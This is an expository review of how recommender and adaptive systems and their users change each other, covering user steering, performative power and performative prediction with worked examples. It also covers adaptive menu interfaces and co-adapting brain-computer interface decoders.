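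People who expected personal recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, and skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds. They also spent less time on each song, apparently to get through more songs. Treating a short listen as a sign of dislike would lead a platform to the wrong conclusion about this behavior.

If people were steering the algorithm for their own benefit, information about it should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations. Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this, which they call surprising. Some participants may have treated the description of the algorithm as a hint about what the researchers wanted. The effect of expecting recommendations is better evidence of steering, because each person saw only one version of the text about recommendations and it didn't say which actions counted. But people who know they will have to judge an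 algorithm's suggestions may just pay more attention.

The survey figure also needs caution. The researchers got "nearly half" by having ChatGPT classify the written answers ten times, and the share it counted as steering had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across runs. The answers themselves are more convincing. One participant hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up because they liked the band and wanted more punk. Another tries to be "purposefully unpredictable" on YouTube, and will leave something playing and walk out of the room.

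Steering also makes randomised trials harder to interpret. Suppose a platform tests a new algorithm and likes go up. As Cen and colleagues point out, users may prefer the new recommendations, or they may dislike them and press "like" more often to steer the algorithm towards other content. The trial shows that the algorithm caused the extra likes, but the platform still has to find out why users gave them.

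A user might also protect her own tastes by ignoring recommendations. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) model such a user in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*. Her opinion is a number between −1 and 1. Her new opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion, the current opinions of people around her and, if she clicks on it, the recommendation. When her opinion moves too far from where it began, she becomes less likely to click.

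Suppose a user has no social network, so her own current opinion replaces other people's. She starts at 0 and always receives recommendations at 1. Her next opinion puts a weight of 0.4 on her original opinion, 0.2 on her current one and 0.4 on the recommendation. If she clicked every time, she would settle at 0.5. Now suppose she tolerates a shift of up to 0.3 from her original opinion, and her chance of clicking halves whenever she exceeds it. One click takes her to 0.4, and ignoring the next recommendation brings her back to about 0.13. Every further click takes her over the limit again, so her chance of clicking shrinks towards zero. In the log, she would appear to be losing interest, although her original taste is intact and she would enjoy the content as much as she did at first.

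Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove a similar result for users in social networks, but they have no data on real people. They generously assume that a user knows exactly how far she has drifted and that her opinion begins to recover as soon as she stops clicking. The motives that participants gave Cen and colleagues also mostly concern what the algorithm will show them next, not what it might do to their tastes.

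### Performative power

Instead of asking why a user changed, an investigator can ask how far a platform is able to move its users at all. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure for this, with competition law in mind. For N users it is

P = max over f of (1/N) · Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is some fact about user u under the present system, such as the hours she spends watching a certain genre, and z_f(u) is what it would be if the platform took action f. "Dist" is the distance between the two. P is the largest average distance across all users that any action would produce. Nobody can test every action, but because P is a maximum, the average effect of any single action is a lower bound on P.

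In the theoretical market that Hardt and colleagues analyse, a monopoly that can personalise has the most power, while two firms that offer interchangeable services may have none. They also show that a firm with little power can do almost no better than learn from its existing data, because it can do little to push people towards more predictable behaviour.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound for online search without help from the search companies. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results page before the user saw it, and recruited 85 people through personal contacts and email. Over five months, the extension chose a layout at random for each new search. They analyzed 45,625 clicks, almost all on Google.

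When the extension did not change the page, the top result got 43% of clicks. Moving it down one place cut its share to 24%, and moving it down two places cut its share by more than half. On searches that normally bring up a shopping box, a lower position combined with a shopping box and advertisements reduced its clicks by 66%.

In every order tested, the top result got the most clicks on average. A search engine that judged its ranking by clicks would therefore find support for any of these orders in its own log. The randomised layouts also showed, as such a log could not, that Google's usual top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension put them there. The ranking therefore does reflect relevance, although position also affects clicks.

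These effects come from the menu users were shown. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues assume that the layout of one search does not influence behaviour in the next, and they kept the changes small enough that people in an initial test did not seem to notice them. This lets them treat each search as a separate trial, but the experiment therefore can't detect a lasting change in what people look for or trust. The definition of performative power does allow for such a change. An investigator could define z as what users pick from a standard menu after months with different versions of a system. That would require a long-running comparison group like the one the film service had.

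## What happens when a system keeps retraining on a user it changes

Retraining a user model on recent data can keep up with outside change, but if the old model changed the user, the new one may change her again. Performative prediction is the theory of predictions that change what they predict, and much of it concerns whether repeated retraining eventually settles on a stable model and how good that model is. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the mathematics for machine learning. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language. Someone who says "I apologise" is performing an apology rather than describing one.

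### Data that depend on the model

A model here is a list of numbers, θ, such as the weights that a film service gives to different genres. A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly model θ does on an example z, so a lower loss is better. In ordinary machine learning the examples come from a fixed distribution D, and training finds the θ with the lowest average loss on it. Perdomo and colleagues replace D with D(θ), the distribution of examples that appears once model θ is in use. A model's average loss on the data it produces is its performative risk:

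PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

The model appears twice in this formula because it determines both the predictions and the data that test them. Retraining takes only the predictions into account. It finds the best model for the data that the current model, θₜ, has produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

A model is a stable point if retraining it on data collected while it is running returns the same model. The optimum is the model with the lowest performative risk, which is a model's expected loss on the data that results from deploying it. The optimum is not always a stable point, so retraining can move the system away from it.

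A small example shows the difference. Suppose a film service gives science fiction a weight w, where 0 means a neutral mix of genres. A user's average taste for the genre is 1 + e·w, so it starts at 1 and shifts by e for each unit of weight. If e is positive, seeing more science fiction makes her like it more. If e is negative, she tires of it. The service's loss is w²/2 − taste × w. The second term rewards it for showing her what she likes, and the first penalises extreme weights. For any fixed taste, the loss is lowest when w equals the taste, so each retraining sets the next weight to 1 + e·w:

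| Times retrained | e = 0.25 | e = −0.5 | e = −1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 0.75 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 0.63 | −0.49 |
| In the long run | settles at 1.33 | settles at 0.67 | swings ever wider |

In the last column, the service shows the user a lot of science fiction and she tires of it. The service then offers less than the neutral mix, her interest returns, and the service overreacts again. Each step responds correctly to the latest data. There is a stable point at 1/(1 − e), or about 0.45, but retraining moves away from that point unless it starts exactly there. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a survey of the field, list this kind of oscillation among the technical risks of retraining.

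### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if users don't react too strongly. Their condition compares three quantities.

Sensitivity, ε, is an upper limit on how far the data move when the model changes by one unit. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. In the film example, ε is the absolute value of e.

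Strong convexity, γ, describes how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. When γ is high, the loss slopes steeply even at a slightly wrong model, which makes the direction of the best model clear. Smoothness, β, limits how much that slope can change when the examples or the model shift by one unit.

The theorem says that if ε < γ/β, there is exactly one stable point, and retraining approaches it from any starting model. After t rounds, the remaining distance is at most

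(εβ/γ)ᵗ × the distance at the start

In the film example, the slope of the loss is w minus the taste. Changing either by one unit changes the slope by one unit, so γ and β are both 1, and retraining converges when e is between −1 and 1. With e = 0.25, the distance to the stable point shrinks to a quarter of its previous value in each round.

The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a short proof of when repeated retraining converges. If two models, A and B, are a distance r apart, their data differ by at most εr. Retraining B gives a model B′ that minimizes the loss on B's data, so the slope of that loss is zero at B′. On A's data, the slope at B′ is at most βεr. Strong convexity makes the slope grow by at least γ for each unit of distance from the minimum, so the model that minimizes the loss on A's data, A′, is at most εβr/γ away from B′. One round of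 retraining therefore multiplies the gap between the two models by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is below 1, Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that repeated retraining converges to the same stable point from any starting model.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is missing. In one of their examples, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least ½ and 1 if it is lower. The retrained model's predictions then alternate between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable point exists. A user who drops a genre as soon as it takes up half her screen would behave this way. The system can also respond abruptly, as when a feed that keeps only the highest-scoring videos replaces one video with another after a tiny change in their scores.

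In another of their examples, the loss is a straight line, with no curvature. Applied to films, it describes a service that shows a user only whichever of two genres she currently prefers. If she otherwise likes both equally but tires even slightly of whatever she sees, the service will switch genres every round.

### A model can fit its user without being the best one

With e = 0.25, retraining settles on a weight of 1.33. The user's taste is then also 1.33, so the model matches it exactly, with a risk of −0.89. The lowest possible risk is −1, at a weight of 2. Her taste at that weight is only 1.5, so the model shows her more science fiction than she wants. Its risk is lower because the extra exposure has increased her taste for science fiction.

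Retraining will not find this optimum. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain why by splitting the performative risk of a new model θ into two parts, where φ is the model now running:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use "learning" for lowering the loss on existing data and "steering" for lowering it by moving people to where the model scores better. Suppose the service is at its stable weight of 1.33 and considers a weight of 2. On current data, the new weight would score −0.67, which is worse than −0.89 because lower is better, so an ordinary test on past records would reject it. Only after the user responded would the score improve by 0.33, to −1.00. If the service tried a weight of 2, the next retraining would reduce it to 1.5 and later ones would return it to 1.33. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, since the data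 at a stable point never contradict the model.

The stable point can differ from the optimum even when the loss doesn't explicitly reward strong tastes. The two would coincide if the service had to minimise only the squared gap between weight and taste. But Perdomo and colleagues give an example, a biased coin whose bias shifts with the forecast, in which they differ under plain squared error. We can apply its formula to a subscriber who picks science fiction on 60% of evenings when the service forecasts 50%. Each extra percentage point in the forecast raises the true figure by a quarter of a point. The stable forecast is 63.3%, which matches the true figure exactly. A forecast of 70% would raise the true figure to only 65%, so it would be five points too high. Yet its average squared error would be 0.2300 instead of 0.2322, because people whose choices are further from 50–50 are easier to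 predict. So even a service judged only on accuracy can score better by changing the user, though the difference is small here.

Retraining loses little if users respond only weakly. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point and an optimum are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data. If the film service limits its weights to between 0 and 2, L is 2. When e = 0.25, the bound is then 1, and the actual gap is 0.67.

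Stronger user responses can remove the optimum. With e = 0.6, the condition for convergence still holds, and retraining settles at a weight of 2.5 with a risk of about −3.1. But a weight of 10 would have a risk of −20, and larger weights would lower the risk further, limited only by whatever maximum the service had set. Perdomo and colleagues prove more generally that performative risk can be concave, as it is here, even when retraining converges.

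At the limit of the theorem's conditions, a stable point may contain no information about the user. If a subscriber picks at random from a service's menu, her picks mirror the menu. A service that sets each month's menu to match her picks from the month before will therefore keep whatever mix it started with, so every mix is a stable point. When retraining no longer changes a model, the reason may be only a self-reinforcing loop.

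### Users who react slowly or remember earlier models

So far, the user's taste has depended only on the model now running. A service that returned to an old model would get the old user back. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the data depend on their previous state as well:

dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ)

Here dₜ is the distribution of data in round t, and the transition map Tr gives the new distribution from the old one and the current model. The equivalent of a stable point is a stable pair, which is a model and a distribution such that the model is the best fit to the distribution and keeping the model leaves the distribution unchanged.

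In one of their versions, only a fraction δ of the population adjusts to the current model in each round:

dₜ = (1 − δ)dₜ₋₁ + δD(θₜ)

This kind of slowness can help the weights settle. The film user with e = −1.2 made the service swing ever wider, but if her taste moves only halfway to its new level each round, the weights are 0, 1, 0.4, 0.46 and 0.45, where they settle. Because her taste still reflects earlier rounds, the service gets a less extreme signal and corrects less.

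Memory does harm when effects accumulate. Brown and colleagues give an example that we can read as a user whose taste is

1 + 0.6 × her taste in the last round + 0.6 × the current weight

Without the middle term, retraining would settle at 2.5. With it, each retraining sets the weight to her last taste, so her taste becomes 1 + 1.2 × its previous value and grows without limit. It would not help to hold the weight fixed until she stopped changing, because each extra unit of weight eventually raises her taste by 1.5 units. For a general response of this type, Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if

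ε(1 + β/γ) < 1

When β and γ are equal, this allows a sensitivity of up to ½, where the earlier theorem allowed up to 1.

They also studied delayed retraining, which leaves a model in place until the data have settled and only then fits a new one. They compared it with retraining every round in a simulation that used the financial records of 18,357 people. Each record appeared in three groups, one reacting to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. When the simulated reactions were weak or moderate, delayed retraining needed fewer new models, but retraining every round always converged in less time overall. In the same cases, accuracy reached a high level well before the models stopped changing, so steady accuracy is poor evidence that users have stopped changing.

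Operators of real systems rarely know how long to wait before retraining. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that the basic theory assumes people reach a new equilibrium after some unspecified time. Drivers may adjust to a navigation system's routes within hours, while loan applicants may take years to learn what a bank's model rewards. The video platform that Luo and colleagues studied updates its profile of a user dozens of times a day, so if a taste takes months to form, nearly every update will use data from someone who is still changing.

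A more serious difficulty is that Brown and colleagues' theorem leaves out lasting change, which is what tutors and exercise apps aim for. Its condition implies that if a system stopped updating its model, a user would end up in the same state wherever she started. That may be true of a user who is briefly bored with space films, but it is false of a pupil who has learned fractions, since she will not forget them when a teaching app returns to its first week's exercises.

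*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows the data to depend in any way on every model deployed so far, and mentions music platforms as an example. It also weakens the goal from a single model that stops changing to a sequence of models that no fixed model would have beaten on the data the sequence produced. This suits a user who keeps changing. But the comparison again uses existing data, and a listener who had used the fixed model would have produced different data.

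### Whether people are predictable at all

Economists were arguing about this problem long before machine learning. In 1928, Oskar Morgenstern wrote that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, he reasoned that a forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome and made the forecast wrong. He thought the same problem affected predictions about society in general.

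In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about election forecasts, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed that a published prediction can be correct even when publishing it affects the outcome. Let R(p) be the outcome when someone publishes the prediction p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. At p = 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the prediction, and at p = 1 it cannot be higher. If R is continuous, so that a small change in the prediction never makes the outcome jump, then the outcome must equal the prediction for at least one value of p, and a forecaster who publishes that value will be right.

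This answers Morgenstern's claim that such forecasts cannot exist, but it gives no method for finding one. For the film user with e = −1.2, a weight of 0.45 would match the taste it produces, but retraining moves the weight away from 0.45. The argument also depends on continuity, which fails for the user who drops a genre once it fills half her screen.

Perdomo (2025) removes both limits in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions efficiently, however abruptly people respond, as long as the outcomes stay within a fixed range. Accurate predictions here match outcomes on average, both overall and across a chosen set of checks, such as the cases with a given forecast or the people in a given group.

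One algorithm that achieves this is K29. Before each forecast, it takes each possible prediction and adds up the errors of past forecasts, giving the most weight to similar cases with similar predictions. A positive total means that forecasts like this one have been too low, and a negative total that they have been too high. The algorithm picks a prediction for which the total is zero (or predicts 0 or 1 if there is none), so the errors cannot keep building up in one direction, whatever happens next. To turn this into a single forecaster, Perdomo stores the prediction rules from all rounds and picks one at random for each new case. The average error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of rounds.

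The randomness is needed when no single prediction can be right. In Perdomo's example, an event's probability is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower otherwise. Any fixed forecast is therefore wrong by one point. But a forecaster who chooses at random, with equal odds, between 50% and a figure just above it is right on average, because the two errors cancel.

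The same example shows why predictions that are accurate on average may be undesirable. A forecaster who stays near 50% is accurate on average but has an average squared error of 0.25, the same as for guessing a fair coin, and no fixed forecast does worse. A forecast of 0% would make the event happen only 1% of the time, and a forecast of 100% would make it happen 99% of the time. Either would reduce the error to 0.01.

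Perdomo built this example to prove a point, so it cannot show how common the problem is. The person in it does almost exactly what the forecaster predicts, which few people would. Perdomo also judges performance only by how predictable the event becomes. Forecasts of 0% and 100% score equally well, though for a user they could mean never seeing a science-fiction film again or seeing almost nothing else. Neither squared error nor accuracy on average measures which outcome the user would want.

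### Current methods

Most methods for reaching a stable point are variations on retraining. Fybish and Susnjak describe regularised versions, which slow the process by preventing large jumps between successive models. In the film example with e = −1.2, if the service moves its weight only halfway to the value that retraining recommends, the weights become 0, 0.5, 0.45 and 0.455, and the swings disappear. Smaller steps don't stabilise the weight for a user with e = 1.2, whose taste grows by more than one unit for each unit of weight. The weight still grows without limit, only more slowly. Smaller steps also leave the stable point where it was, so they cannot bring the service any closer to the optimum.

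A service can also collect more data before each deployment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a "greedy" strategy, which updates the live model after every new example, with a "lazy" one, which processes many examples before releasing a new version. The greedy strategy works well when people respond weakly to the model, but the lazy one converges faster when they respond strongly. The lazy strategy can also require fewer deployments, though it needs more data.

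To find the optimum, a service has to learn how people would respond to models it is not using. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a method by Jagadeesan and colleagues that adapts multi-armed bandits for this. An ordinary bandit algorithm gets only the reward of the arm it played, but the service also gets the data, so it can calculate how any other model would score on them and then allow for how far the data might move. Suppose the service is using a weight of 1, measures a taste of 1.25, and knows that e is between −0.25 and 0.25. At a weight of −1, the user's taste would be between 0.75 and 1.75, so the loss would be at least 1.25. The current loss is −0.75, so the service can rule out a weight of −1 without trying it. At a weight of 2, the loss could be anywhere from −1 to 0, so that weight is worth testing.

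Finally, a service can try several models, fit an equation to how people responded and use it to calculate the optimum. After trying weights of 0 and 1 and seeing tastes of 1 and 1.25, it could infer that e = 0.25 and go straight to 2. This is fast, but it depends on the equation being right. If the user's taste stops rising at 1.25, a weight of 2 scores −0.5, which is worse than the −0.78 that simple retraining would have scored by settling at 1.25. Kehrenberg and colleagues report attempts to guard against such errors by choosing the model with the best worst-case result over a range of plausible responses.

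### One user instead of a population

These results mostly concern a population that shares one model, and several of their assumptions fit a single user poorly.

A service has only a sample from the distribution D(θ). Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining still gets close to the stable point if each round has enough independent examples. If each example consists of m numbers, the required sample size grows in proportion to (1/(εδ))ᵐ, where δ is how close to the stable point the model has to get. With ε = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring constants, each round needs 40 examples if m is one but 64,000 if m is three. A typical user of Luo and colleagues' platform, who watches 400 videos a day, would take 160 days to supply 64,000 examples. Even those would not meet the requirement, because successive videos watched by one person are not independent. The requirement is a worst case, though,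 and a real system might manage with far fewer examples.

Averages over a population can also look stable when individuals are not. Suppose a service has two equal groups of users, one with e = 1.2 and the other with e = −1.2. If it uses the same weight for everyone, the average taste is always 1, whatever the weight, so retraining settles immediately, with the two groups' tastes at 2.2 and −0.2. If it instead gives each person her own weight, the first group's weights climb without limit and the second group's swing back and forth by growing amounts. The shared model was stable only because the groups' opposite reactions cancelled out, and personalisation removes that cancellation.

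Perdomo's guarantee for a single forecaster has a similar gap because it assumes that each new case comes from the same unchanging population. Like Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' work on past data, it also assumes that predictions don't change a person's recorded features, which is unrealistic over several months. The guarantee for K29 itself is more robust because it holds for any sequence of cases, including one produced by a single person who reacts to everything she has been shown. But it ensures only that the errors average out over a long period.

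In the theory, people can also react to a model's exact parameters. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that users normally see only the model's output, and two models with different parameters can show a user exactly the same films. Some newer work therefore measures sensitivity by how much the data change when the predictions change, which is closer to what a user experiences.

It is hard to tell whether this applies to a particular system. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that people respond by a fixed rule, let alone measure how strongly they respond, and past records are often not enough to identify the effect of a prediction. They recommend reading their theorems as conditional statements: if people's responses are weak enough, simple retraining is sensible. Experiments have done little to show when this condition holds. Kehrenberg and colleagues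 know of no dataset that records how real people responded to a series of different models. Most experiments in the field take a fixed dataset, often the same credit records that Brown and colleagues used, and add a mathematical rule for how the people in it would react.

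## When the person and the machine both learn

The convergence theorem for retraining assumes that people respond to a model by a fixed rule, but people who use a tool every day get better at using it. A user learns where to find a program's commands, or how hard to tense a muscle to move an artificial hand, and her skill fits the tool as it was while she practised. If the tool also adapts to her while she learns, researchers call the process co-adaptation.

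Since the 1980s, designers have used the word "hunting" for one way that mutual adaptation can go wrong. In engineering, a machine hunts if it keeps overshooting its target. Benyon and Murray, in *Applying user modelling to human-computer interaction design*, cite papers from 1982 and 1987 that raised the problem for adaptive software. The system changes its interface to suit the user just when she has changed her habits to suit the old interface. She then has to learn the new version, and her mistakes while learning may trigger further changes.

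A system can slow its user down even when each change improves the layout, because she has to relearn where things are. Suppose a better menu layout saves her 0.2 seconds per command, but she loses 10 seconds in total by looking for commands in their old places. She needs 50 commands to make up the lost time. If her work varies so much that the system has to rearrange the menu every 40 commands to keep that saving, she saves 8 seconds with each layout and loses 10, so she would have been faster with a menu that never moved.

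Benyon and Murray think the main difficulty is timing, because a system has to find natural breaks in the user's work to make changes. They also ask whether it should change anything without the user's agreement.

### Copying commands instead of moving them

Early experiments with adaptive menus gave contradictory results. *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues, 2006) describes a success from 1985 and a failure from 1989, in which menus that reordered themselves by frequency of use slowed people down and disoriented them. Results also differed for "split menus", which move the most useful commands to a section at the top. They helped people in a 1994 study that changed the layout at most once per session, but in a 2004 study, where the layout could change after every selection, people did worse than with a menu that never changed.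 Gajos and colleagues suspect that the pace of change explains the difference, though the studies may have differed in other ways.

Gajos and colleagues designed a split interface, which copies commands instead of moving them. They added a toolbar to Microsoft Word that showed up to eight predicted commands and left the rest of the screen unchanged, so users could still find buttons where they had learned to look. They compared this with a "moving interface", which took buttons out of pop-up menus and put them on the main toolbar, pushing other buttons along. In theory, the moving interface should have saved more effort, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach.

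Twenty-six people tried the split and moving interfaces, an unchanging one, and one that highlighted predicted buttons, on realistic tasks such as completing a flowchart. They ranked the split interface highest, but their task times showed almost no differences. In a second experiment, eight researchers clicked a series of buttons as fast as they could. They were significantly faster with the split interface than with the unchanging one. The moving interface's gain over the unchanging one was not quite significant (p = 0.073), and the split and moving interfaces did not differ significantly in speed. The case for copying buttons rather than moving them therefore rests more on people's preferences than on their speed.

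Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, then tested two properties of the extra toolbar. Accuracy was the share of occasions on which it contained the button a person needed next, which the researchers set at 50% or 70%. In the predictable version, the toolbar held the eight most recently used buttons, a rule that most participants worked out. In the other version its contents changed at random. All 23 participants used all four combinations, clicking 60 buttons with each:

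| | Random, 50% | Random, 70% | Predictable, 50% | Predictable, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task (seconds) | 196 | 176 | 199 | 177 |
| Used the toolbar when it had the right button | 69% | 89% | 73% | 84% |
| "Frustrating" (1 to 7) | 4.23 | 2.55 | 3.50 | 2.73 |
| "In control" (1 to 7) | 3.19 | 4.27 | 4.41 | 5.05 |
| "Knew when it would have what I needed" (1 to 7) | 1.95 | 2.64 | 3.24 | 4.24 |

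Higher accuracy cut the time by a tenth and made the toolbar less frustrating. Predictability had no measurable effect on speed, but it made people feel more in control and gave them a better idea of when the toolbar would help. The researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction and use of the toolbar.

Participants learned how accurate the toolbar was as they used it. On average they estimated its accuracy at 50% for the less accurate version and 69% for the more accurate one, both almost exactly right, and they relied on it accordingly. In a small eye-tracking test, people turned to the toolbar first 79% of the time when it was more accurate and 66% when it was less accurate. Counting toolbar clicks would therefore miss some of the system's correct predictions, because people who had learned not to trust the toolbar would look there less often.

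This experiment shows that unpredictability slows people down only slightly when it is confined to a separate strip of the screen. The familiar buttons never moved, so even random changes couldn't undo anything participants had learned. The researchers also dictated every click, so the machine had no personal habits to learn. Unpredictability would probably matter much more if an algorithm shuffled the familiar buttons.

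Even a menu that predicts well can hinder learning. *Design Space and Evaluation Challenges of Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (Findlater and Gajos, 2009) describes experiments with split menus in which high accuracy made people efficient but left them less aware of features they hadn't used and hurt their performance on new tasks. Such users may end up in a self-reinforcing loop because they don't know that better commands exist.

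### Counting the cost of relearning

A system can also estimate the disruption before it changes anything. *Adapting User Interfaces with Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Todi, Bailly and colleagues, 2021) describes a menu planner that does this. The planner can move, swap or regroup items, or leave the menu as it is. It chooses by estimating how long a user would take to find each item before and after a change, giving more weight to the items she uses most.

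The estimates cover three ways of searching a menu: reading from the top, skipping to the group that looks relevant, and going straight to a remembered position. Suppose a user reads from the top and expects an item at position e, but the planner has moved it down to position a. Her search time is

T(a) = T(e) + T_c + (a − e)·δ + pointing time

T(e) is the time she takes to reach the old position. T_c is a fixed penalty for the surprise of not finding the item there, and δ is the time she needs to read each further item carefully. She reads familiar items faster, in δ/(1 + B), where B measures memory and rises each time she selects an item, then fades afterwards.

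If B is 3 for the first few items, she reaches the third item in 3 × δ/4, or 0.75δ. If the planner moves that item to seventh place, she needs 4.75δ plus the surprise penalty. Even without the penalty or the time to point, that is more than six times as long. The same change would slow a newcomer much less, because she has no expected position to unlearn.

The planner simulates sequences of changes several steps ahead, including the user's clicks and learning between changes. It then makes the first change in the best sequence and plans again after the next session. In a conservative setting, it scores each change by the search method the change helps least, to avoid harming users who search in an unexpected way.

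In simulations, the planner improved the predicted search time in 92.7% of trials. This is weak evidence, because the same models were used to plan the changes and to evaluate them. Todi and colleagues also tested 18 people on menus of 15 items. Selecting an item took 2,162 milliseconds on average with the planner, 2,283 with a menu that never changed and 2,298 with one sorted by frequency. The planner was significantly faster than both, by 5 to 6%. Sorting by frequency did worst on items below the top three, which took 2,799 milliseconds to select, compared with 2,454 with the planner. Participants complained that the reordering stopped them from remembering where things were.

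Some of the planner's advantage may come from grouping related items rather than from accounting for the effort of relearning. The menus started in random order, and the planner knew which items belonged together, while sorting by frequency ignored this. Participants who liked the planner's menus mentioned the groups. Comparing the planner with a copy that had the surprise penalty set to zero would better test whether accounting for relearning helps. Each participant made only 60 selections per menu, so the experiment can't show whether planning prevents hunting over months of use.

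### Why a fast decoder can hold its user back

Unlike menu users, who can read the labels when they lose their place, users of brain-computer interfaces have no labels to fall back on. These devices use an algorithm called a decoder to turn recorded brain activity into commands, such as cursor movements. The decoder must be trained on examples of the user's signals to interpret them, and the user must see what her signals do to learn which ones work.

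A toy model shows why the decoder's speed matters. Imagine that the signal the user produces and the signal the decoder expects are two points on a line, a distance g apart. In each round she closes a share a of the gap while the decoder closes a share b. The new gap is

(1 − a − b) × g

If both close half the gap, they meet at once. If both close all of it, they swap places every round, as in the corridor. If a = 1.2 and b = 1, the gap grows by a fifth each round, even though either learner would reach the other if the other stood still.

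The speeds also determine how much of the learning the user does. If she and the decoder eventually meet, she has covered a/(a + b) of the original gap. With a = 0.1, she covers a tenth of it when b = 0.9, half when b = 0.1, and all of it when b = 0 and the decoder never moves. A fast decoder gives her control sooner but leaves her less to learn. In this model all meeting points are equally good, but some real brain signals are much easier to tell apart than others. A decoder that adapts quickly to a beginner's first attempts may settle on weak signals that she could have improved.

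The toy model leaves out how people consolidate a skill through practice. If the decoder changes overnight, the brain activity that moved the cursor left yesterday may move it somewhere else today. *Co-adaptation when the algorithm learns too fast for humans*, an article from the telecoms company Orange, warns that recalibrating a decoder too quickly worsens performance and hinders the user's learning.

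Animal experiments show how much a user can learn when the decoder does not change. Lebedev (2017), in *Emergence of a Stable Cortical Map for Neuroprosthetic Control*, describes work by Ganguly and Carmena in which monkeys controlled a cursor with the activity of 10 to 15 neurons. The researchers trained the decoder once and then kept it fixed for several weeks. The monkeys' brain activity changed and then settled into a stable pattern that gave accurate control. The monkeys also learned to use decoders in which the researchers had randomly shuffled the neurons' weights, so the decoder did not have to fit its user well at first.

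Constant updating can prevent such a pattern from forming. The review *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* reports that learning suffers when researchers completely retrain a decoder every day, changing the neural signals it uses, but that occasional updates produce signs of skill similar to those with a fixed decoder. *Closed-Loop Decoder Adaptation Shapes Neural Plasticity for Skillful Neuroprosthetic Control* (Orsborn, Moorman and colleagues, 2014) showed that monkeys could improve while the decoder adapted. The monkeys retained the skill, and it resisted interference from the brain networks that control natural movement.

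Merel, Pianto and colleagues (2015), in *Encoder-Decoder Optimization for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, prove that under their assumptions, co-adaptation can never beat the best fixed decoder combined with the best possible learning by the user. Whatever decoder co-adaptation ends with, a designer who knew it in advance could have installed it at the start. But designers rarely know it in advance, and a beginner might find it too hard to learn, so there is still reason to let a decoder adapt after its first calibration.

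Recorded signals also drift for reasons unrelated to learning. *Closed-Loop Neuroprosthetics* argues that drift is inevitable and that everyday use will require continuous recalibration. The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate outside change from induced change. Drift is an outside change, which the decoder has to follow. The user's growing skill is induced by the decoder, and a decoder that adapts to it too quickly can destroy that skill. Both reach the decoder as changes in the signals, which makes them hard to distinguish.

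### Two pilots and a decoder that mostly stayed put

The most detailed human evidence comes from *The Cybathlon BCI race* (Perdikis, Tonin and colleagues, 2018), which describes training two men paralysed by spinal cord injuries for the 2016 Cybathlon, an international competition for disabled people who use assistive technology. Each pilot used a cap with 16 electrodes to control a running figure in a video game. He imagined moving both hands to make it spin and both feet to make it jump, and on some stretches he had to withhold commands. Correct commands sped the figure up and wrong ones slowed it down. A pilot would finish the course in 54 seconds with perfect control, 162 with no commands and 240 with constant errors.

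After an initial calibration, the pilots practised with live feedback and then in the game, usually at home. The researchers trained new decoders after every session but discarded most of them because they performed about as well as the one already in use. They recalibrated the working decoder only twice for each pilot.

| | Pilot 1, early | Pilot 1, late | Pilot 2, early | Pilot 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
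| Race time (seconds) | 139.2 | 116.5 | 145.9 | 117.9 |
| Correct commands | 53.8% | 93.8% | 81.9% | 96.8% |

The early and late figures are averages over the first and last four racing sessions. A better decoder could produce the same gains, so these figures don't show whether the pilots or the decoder learned. Perdikis and colleagues therefore measured how clearly each pilot's brain signals differed between imagining hands and imagining feet. This measure comes from the recorded brain activity, so improving the decoder cannot raise it directly. It rose gradually in both men and kept rising after the last recalibration. The signals that improved were among those the decoder used, as we would expect if the pilots were learning from its feedback.

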